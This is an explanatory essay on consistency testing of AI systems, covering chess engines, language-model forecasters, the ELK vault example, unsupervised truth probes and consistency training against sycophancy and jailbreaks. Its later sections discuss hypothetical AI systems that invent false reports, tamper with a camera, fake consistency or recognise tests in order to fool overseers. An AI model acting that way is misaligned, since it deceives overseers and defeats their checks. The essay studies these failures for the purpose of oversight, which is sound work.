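Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (that player will win), with 0 for a draw. People can see whether Leela wins its games, but not whether a rating of 0.3 is right. Fluri and colleagues took four relations from the rules of chess:

- If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it must not change the rating.
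- If White and Black exchange positions, only the colours change, so the rating must stay the same.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it must not change either side's prospects.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should barely change them, because the ratings assume that both sides play their best moves.

They tested the last three relations on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces each. They transformed each of these in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in rating.

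| Relation | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

About 180 of the 200,000 random positions had a gap larger than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. The move gave White a chance to checkmate, so Leela's estimate then fell to zero.

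More search makes Leela stronger and more consistent. Over the whole range that Fluri and colleagues tried, from 1 node (a possible continuation) per position to 3,200, the share of gaps above 0.25 fell from 11.2 to 0.03 per cent, which is a large improvement. Going from the 400 nodes used in these tests to 3,200 reduced violations for recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. Fluri and colleagues call this slow progress.

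Consistency is a less reliable guide when the engines differ in design. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine: one rates positions with a neural network, and the other uses features hand-designed by chess experts. The hand-designed version needed about 50 times as much search to play equally well. At equal strength, exchanging colours produced gaps above 0.5 in 0.9 per cent of positions for the neural version and 0.2 per cent for the hand-designed version.

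They then gave the hand-designed version no more search than the neural one, which made it much the weaker player. Its violation rate for exchanged colours was 1.0 per cent, almost the same as the stronger engine's 0.9 per cent, but its rate for board transformations was 6.9 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for the stronger engine. So a tester who ranked the two engines by violation rate could find a large difference in quality or almost none, depending on the relation.

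The choice of positions matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies similar relations to language models that evaluate chess positions, describes two earlier studies of Stockfish. The later study used deeper searches, positions from real games and several versions of the engine, and found Stockfish much more consistent than the earlier one had.

### Searching for violations

When violations are this rare, random sampling wastes most of its tests. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many generations:

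1. Generate 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Rotate each one by 180 degrees and measure how much Leela's rating changes.
3. Select the positions with the largest changes.
4. Exchange pieces between pairs of them, then alter each one slightly at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new positions.

With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in about five of 50,000 positions (0.01 per cent). The genetic algorithm examined the same number of positions and found such gaps in about 45 (0.09 per cent). Fluri and colleagues base their figure of up to nine times more failures on this comparison. Two further runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 per cent, so the exact multiple means little. The algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling did (8.9 per cent against 15 per cent).

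Because the algorithm concentrates on difficult positions, the share of violations it finds doesn't measure the violation rate in ordinary use, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply. If the search finds no violation, the tester learns something about how hard violations are to find but can't report a percentage.

A tester who can look inside a model can search more directly for failures that random tests miss. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction changed only if it had started close to 50 per cent. They then used the model's internal weights to find the fact it relied on most, and paraphrased that one. Half of the "no breach" predictions changed to "breach", while only 7 per cent changed in the other direction.

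### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by the now outdated March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wrote 380 questions with 1,220 variants. Some pairs asked for the probabilities that an event would and would not happen. Other sets reworded a question, or asked for a quantity in successive years, such as the men's 100-metre record, which can never get slower. The last set used Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A).

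| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The table gives the share of "strong" violations, which scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random variation explains only part of them. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, 6 per cent of the tests produced strong violations, compared with about 31 per cent for paraphrases.

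GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo except on Bayes' rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complicated relations may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the scale exaggerates how badly both models did on Bayes' rule. For negation, the score is how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. The rates for different relations are therefore not comparable.

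Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. If a trusted forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A high and a low estimate of the bank's chance of failure could then each prove accurate if published, so two different answers to the same question would not necessarily mean that one is wrong. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover this case.

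In their last test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail. The researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse in ten ways and required that a worse record never lead to a more favourable decision. The model broke this relation for 78 suspects, or 5 per cent. Most of these cases involved the answer "undecided", and only 10 were switches between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was fairly consistent because each case had only a few features, which a simple rule can handle. A rule can satisfy the relation and still be unjust, for example by refusing bail to everyone.

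### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

A tester needs a common unit to compare forecasters across many relations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

One way to measure inconsistency between probabilities is to treat each one as a price in a prediction market. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. Prices have to move as people trade, because otherwise a trader could repeat a winning bet forever and every inconsistency would be worth an infinite profit.

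Let a be the forecast that an event will happen and b the forecast that it won't. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the total profit is the same either way. That profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

V is zero if a and b add up to 1. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60 per cent chance. Both a and b are 0.6, so each square root is √0.24 ≈ 0.490, and V = −2 ln 0.980 ≈ 0.041. The trader collects this amount by moving both prices to 0.5. The trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.182 dollars on the winner and gains ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.223 dollars on the loser, for a profit of about four cents whoever wins.

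Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent. V for the election forecasts is about four times this threshold. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also add up to a total ten points away from 100, but their V is about 0.057. This strictness is reasonable because the difference between a 1 per cent and an 11 per cent risk usually matters more than that between 50 and 60.

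### Which checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten logical checks to forecasters built from eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A language model wrote sets of related questions, and another model call rejected sets that didn't have the required logical relationship. Each check used 200 sets based on prediction market questions and 300 based on news articles, but fewer for o1-preview because of its cost.

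The events had already happened, but only after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare inconsistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

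| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
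| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. Paleka and colleagues write that some checks have a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, but in their results only the conditional check does, and only on market questions. They compared at most 14 forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation below about 0.53 would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only the "and" check and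 the two conditional checks have correlations above that on both sets of questions.

The differences may arise partly because some checks are easier for an ignorant forecaster to pass. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only "but" and the two conditional checks, one of which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. The three checks it fails have the highest correlations on the news questions.

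Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. Averaged over all ten checks, guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rate on a general test of college-level knowledge correlated with the Brier score not much less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure, which compares each inconsistency with the sampling error of an honest but imprecise forecaster, correlated more strongly than either, at 0.85 and 0.66.

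### Grading a forecaster and judging a forecast

*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes evaluating models by coherence instead of labels, summarises this work as finding that consistency predicts forecast accuracy. That is fair for some of the checks when they are used to compare forecasters. But the correlations are between averages over hundreds of questions, so they don't show whether to believe a single forecast, which is what a user usually wants to know.

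Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of a recession and an 80 per cent chance of no recession. These probabilities pass the negation check because they add up to 100 per cent, but both are wrong if the forecaster has overlooked a banking crisis. The forecaster may still deserve a high rank if it makes such mistakes less often than its competitors.

A failed check is not much help with a single forecast either, because it doesn't show which of the related forecasts is wrong. Within each task in the LLMORPH experiment, relations flagged right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

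An averaged score can therefore help someone choose between two forecasters before the events happen. To decide how much to trust a particular forecast, that person needs evidence about the event, or about how often the forecaster has been right on similar questions.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making them consistent might also make them more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent through prompting. When they told it to write out the opposite question and consider both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. But strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

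Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which uses the trader's prices to correct a model's forecasts. It takes a question, generates the related questions for a check, and asks the model for a forecast on each question, including the original. Then it calculates the consistent prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question.

The corrected answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model answers 50 per cent to a question, 60 per cent to a paraphrase of it, and 70 per cent to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The tool corrects the first answer to about 55 per cent by combining it with the second, and the second to about 65 per cent by combining it with the third, so the two are still about 10 points apart. Paleka and colleagues applied the tool to its own output, up to four times, to bring the answers closer together. Using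 all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and applying the tool four times would take 49⁴, or nearly six million, at an estimated 2,500 dollars per question. They therefore tried only a few checks, on GPT-4o mini.

| Checks used for the repair | Inconsistency on those checks | Conditional check | Average of all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
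| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of repair. Every repair reduced inconsistency on the check it used, but did not reliably improve other checks or accuracy. Repairing negation more than doubled the inconsistency on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing expected evidence lowered average inconsistency on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected this repair to help generally, but they don't regard the improvement as clear evidence.

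A correction with a guaranteed profit can still make an individual forecast worse, because the guarantee covers all the forecasts in a set together. In the election example, the trader moved both candidates from 60 to 50 per cent. If the first candidate wins, 60 was the better forecast for that candidate, and all the improvement comes from the forecast for the other candidate. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so it has no such guarantee. If a model answers negated questions less accurately than plain ones, combining the two answers tends to make the original forecast worse.

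*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports better results, with significant improvements in both consistency and accuracy, from a method that also uses the forecaster's reasoning. The method collects a probability and a written explanation for every question in a related group, then examines the explanations when reconciling the probabilities. The improvement is plausible because an explanation can show which forecast rests on a mistake. If the forecaster took a candidate's withdrawal into account in only one of two forecasts, only the other forecast should be changed, but the trader's formula would change both.

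### Newer forecasters

Results from newer models depend on how demanding the checks are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple consistency measures, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains in which one outcome implies the next. Both measures compare outcomes of the same event. If the model sees all the outcomes at once, this is easier than answering separate questions consistently.

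*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test. Models give the probability that a stock's future return will fall within a given range, and the test calculates the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from all the forecasts together, instead of checking selected relations between them. Such profits were common and often sizeable. They were higher when the forecasts had richer logical connections, even for models that were more coherent on simpler tasks.

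Training a model on forecasting questions doesn't improve every kind of consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies the same ten checks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after this training. The guaranteed profit fell by 15 per cent overall and by 75 per cent on the "and" check, but it rose by 46 per cent on the negation check, from 0.043 to 0.063.

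A low profit can also be misleading. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models seemed more coherent at least partly because they were becoming "more confidently degenerate", and that its measure could not distinguish this degeneracy from coherence. A forecaster that gives one candidate 100 per cent and the other zero leaves a trader no guaranteed profit, even if it picked the candidate by alphabetical order. A tester needs some election results to distinguish it from a well-informed forecaster.

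For long-range forecasts, the first outcomes to check against are due in 2028. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions, based on 900 questions about events before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The one forecaster they ran on these sets, based on GPT-4o, failed 49 per cent of the negation checks. Anyone can run a newer model on the same questions now, record how inconsistent its answers are, and compare that with its accuracy once the outcomes are known.

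## Consistency as a training signal and as a means of oversight

An overseer can eventually check a forecast for 2028 against events, but some answers never have an outcome to check against. If an AI system reports that a plan is safe, and the plan is too complicated for anyone to follow, the overseer may only be able to compare that report with the system's other answers.

### The cost of a consistent falsehood

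Cross-checking can help an overseer detect false reports because true statements are consistent with one another. Suppose an AI system that manages a warehouse falsely reports that 500 boxes arrived on Monday. An overseer can ask separately how much shelf space is free, when the lorry left the depot and how much the company owes the supplier. A truthful system can look up each fact independently, but a system that invents the delivery has to work out what each fact would be if the delivery were real and make all the invented facts match. With 20 linked facts, an overseer has 190 pairs to compare.

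This argument applies to answers the system makes up, not to honest mistakes. If a faulty scanner recorded the boxes incorrectly and the system calculates everything else from that record, its answers will agree without extra effort because they share the same error. The overseer will catch the mistake only by asking about something that doesn't depend on the scanner, such as the weight of the lorry.

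*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which even the argument about inventions may fail. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. The system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?"

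People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would give the same answers in those situations. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. If the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

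Comparing answers across many situations might tell the two apart. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the system stops him. The system normally has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. But some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. People can see that a plan accesses that location but don't know that it matters.

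With these plans, the diamond looks safe in about half of the videos. A person who thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely will attribute half of those videos to each. Over many runs, the two reporters therefore give different patterns of answers:

| Reporter | Reports tampering | Reports diamond safe | Reports both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
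| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The human simulator almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. Each answer looks plausible alone, but it is suspicious that the two so rarely appear together, and training could penalise that. If the trainers also choose the sets of situations at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other answers it has to match. Christiano and colleagues suggest that answering honestly might then take less computation than any other way of passing.

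They also raise the objection that a reporter can learn to "look consistent" instead. They suspect this is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. In practice, people who choose between consistent stories also rely on other assumptions, such as that simple rules which worked before will keep working.

A reporter could fake consistency by starting from the human simulator's answers, looking for suspicious patterns like the one in the table, and adjusting its answers to remove them. Most of the computation this takes depends on how complicated the human picture of the world is. The computation needed for honest translation depends on the predictor, which might be a trillion times more complicated. For a system that far ahead of its overseers, faking consistency could therefore take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and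 colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and leave open whether some check would favour the direct translator.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the report, responds to a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers by describing another way to cheat. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one possible world that fits the video. Its answers will agree with one another because they all describe that world, even though it may not be the real one.

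### Contrast-consistent search

Experiments on language models can test part of this dispute. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, claimed that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to satisfy. They used this to look for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

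1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the last word doesn't dominate the result.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true.

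The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of p⁺ and the "no" statement a probability of p⁻, it tries to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term turns the negation check into a training objective. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. For 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and for 1 and 0 it is zero.

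The loss is also zero when the probe assigns 0 to "cats are mammals" and 1 to "cats are not mammals". Because the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported whichever was more accurate. This takes labels, but a few statements known to be true or false would be enough, and they describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

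The probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, which suggests that the activations can contain a correct answer even when the output is wrong.

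### Why other features pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, by returning p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero on every question. They also proved that any probe can be changed to track an arbitrary property without changing its loss.

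The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may not even be able to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added a distracting feature to the text.

In one experiment, researchers gave the Chinchilla model film reviews, and the task was to tell the positive ones from the negative ones. When the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

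A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", which was unrelated to the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies, but didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer she would give on companies and the right answer on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting values.

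These results resemble the human simulator problem on a small scale. A character's opinions can be as coherent as the truth, so a consistency check may find either. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more relations would rule out "Banana" and "Shed" but not the beliefs of simulated people. Representing what different political groups and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

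Consistency also probably did not explain the original success. Farquhar and colleagues compared the probes with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In an earlier analysis they cite, principal component analysis was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as the probes in Burns and colleagues' own experiments. The success probably came mostly from pairing the statements and subtracting the averages.

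*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for the same problem, that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. The method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from its members. This should remove a distraction like Alice's opinion if the clusters group the activations by that opinion.

### Coherence across many labels

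Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label a whole set of statements true or false, and looks for the labels that best fit together. The score for a set of labels is

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled statements, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels.

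Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one statement in each of the two opposing pairs must be true, which leaves four logically consistent sets of labels. Mutual predictability is highest for the set that labels both honesty and correct code as more harmless, because a model trained on human text assigns those labels a high probability together.

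Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It removes any contradiction this causes and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck early on.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

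| Task | Labels from people or the benchmark | Labels from GPT-4o | Coherent labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

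The table shows accuracy on test questions. On the last task, people were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the method drew out an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues wrote that the results at first seemed "too good to be true". They repeated the work with the answers removed from the files, and one of them replicated the results on another model with separate code. They could not rule out that Llama's original training data included the public benchmarks.

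They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. They used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on them, which is a program that scores replies during further training. On average, the resulting assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. A different reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

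Logical consistency contributed less than the method's name suggests, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to mutual predictability. Without logical consistency, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately. But when the task was to compare replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, the search almost always ended by giving every pair the same label.

In another control, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until the set was exactly as accurate as the coherent labels. Models did better with the coherent labels, which Wen and colleagues suspect is because these fit the model's own understanding. If so, the wrong labels that remain among them probably fit it too, which makes them consistent errors.

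*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a single theory of this method, debate between models, and repeated training on a model's own labels. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood that the pretrained model assigns to a model's behaviours, so the most coherent behaviours are those the pretrained model could describe most briefly. In this theory, information about the world comes from pretraining. If the pretraining text is mostly wrong about something, it is not obvious how maximising coherence could correct the error.

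The method also fails if the model has no reason to think of the concept the tester wants. Wen and colleagues counted poems as good if they mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than guessing.

### Harder tests

Benchmarks tend to lack the features that mislead such methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added these features to their test data. In place of Wen and colleagues' search, they tested a method that needs less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy. In this method, the model labels the examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes.

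Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

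Malicious computer commands are rare, so an overseer who wants to detect them will mostly have safe ones to train on. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned without labels scored above 0.75.

A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The statements are unrelated to computer commands, but they served as anchors: the probe learned from them which direction in the activations meant "true". The advantage depended on the model, and the same probe scored only 0.67 on one with 8 billion parameters. Combining such anchors with consistency helped only sometimes in the other tests.

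The methods were also overconfident on questions without a correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, the scores for the opinions were about as extreme as those for the maths. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

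Alice's opinion misled a probe, but a user's opinion can also mislead the model itself. A model that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user says they prefer it, a tendency called sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models to satisfy an invariance relation instead:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", with a choice of answers.
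2. Record its response.
3. Add a cue that should not matter, such as "I like answer A", where A is wrong.
4. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

Another version of the training makes the model's activations match instead of its words. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. Matching words worked better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to keep the model from refusing.

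Irpan and colleagues also gave the models a general knowledge test without cues, to check that the training hadn't made them worse at other tasks. The first version of the training did not lower their scores, and it raised those of the two largest Gemma models by about two standard errors. For comparison, they trained the same models on responses written by the older GPT-3.5. This training did worse on both measures for every model except the smallest, where it tied on sycophancy. Training on the current model's responses seems to work better because the model doesn't learn an older model's mistakes.

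The relation here has a direction because the developers know that the cue is irrelevant. They use the model's answer to the plain question as the training target for the altered question, never the reverse. But they don't know whether that answer is right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour.

### When training includes the relations

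Consistency training can improve a model while making the metamorphic relation used in training useless for testing it. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 plain questions correctly. When a user suggests a wrong answer, the model switches to it on 300 questions, 200 that it had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered with a different wrong answer.

| | Before training | After perfect training |
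|---|---|---|
| Right answers to plain questions | 800 | 800 |
| Right answers with the cue | 600 | 800 |
| Violations | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong plain answers that the relation flags | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The trained model is clearly better, but its remaining 200 errors are now all consistent.

Training on a relation rewards consistent wrong answers as much as consistent right ones, so the result depends on which are easier to learn. Wen and colleagues found that giving every example the same label is often very easy to learn. Even when training avoids this outcome, better results on one relation may not carry over to others. For example, when ArbitrageForecaster adjusted its forecasts to satisfy the negation relation, they got worse on the conditional check.

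A tester learns more from a relation that the model didn't train on. Irpan and colleagues tested their models on questions from a different source than the training questions, but kept the same kind of cue, in which a user suggests a wrong answer. The results show that the models learned to ignore the cue and didn't just memorise the examples. To find out whether the models had become more reliable in general, a tester would need a relation that doesn't follow from the one used in training, such as reordering the options or asking for the same fact in reverse.

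Held-out relations become less reliable as checks when a developer repeatedly uses them to select models. Suppose a bad model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a held-out check, and the developer discards every model that fails and trains another. After 20 bad models, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The developer has selected for models that pass the check, even without training on the relation. It is safer for someone else to hold the relations and report results rarely.

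The tester should also ask related questions in separate sessions with no shared memory. In a single conversation, a system that has claimed 500 boxes arrived can read its own claim and adjust its answer about shelf space to match. The linearity test's guarantee likewise assumes that the program's answer to one input doesn't depend on what else the tester has asked. Mixing the related questions with unrelated ones makes it harder for the system to recognise the test.

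Separate sessions prevent a system from adjusting its later answers to fit its earlier ones, but they don't stop it from following a consistent rule. Two copies of a human simulator that receive the same video will reach the same conclusion without communicating.

For that reason, the tester also needs anchors, which are questions with known answers hidden among the others. An anchor is more useful if most people would get it wrong, because easy questions may not expose a human simulator, which answers correctly whenever people would. In the vault example, the tester could secretly swap the diamond for a good fake and then ask where the real one is.

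Even this is limited if the test cases are used for training, because the reporter can then learn to simulate a better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of building richer training data and argue that none solves the problem in the worst case.

### A test of political even-handedness

Sometimes satisfying the metamorphic relation is itself the goal. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated test of whether a language model treats opposing political views alike. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives an example in which one request asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and another asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Fortune (2025) quotes the standard as "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and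 a few bullet points for the other violates the relation.

Nobody has to decide whether the law is good or what an ideal essay about it would say. This is useful because "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and the automated version covers thousands of prompts.

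A model could pass by refusing both requests, so the test also counts refusals. It separately measures how well the model acknowledges opposing perspectives. But two equally detailed essays can both contain false claims, and the comparison won't reveal them.

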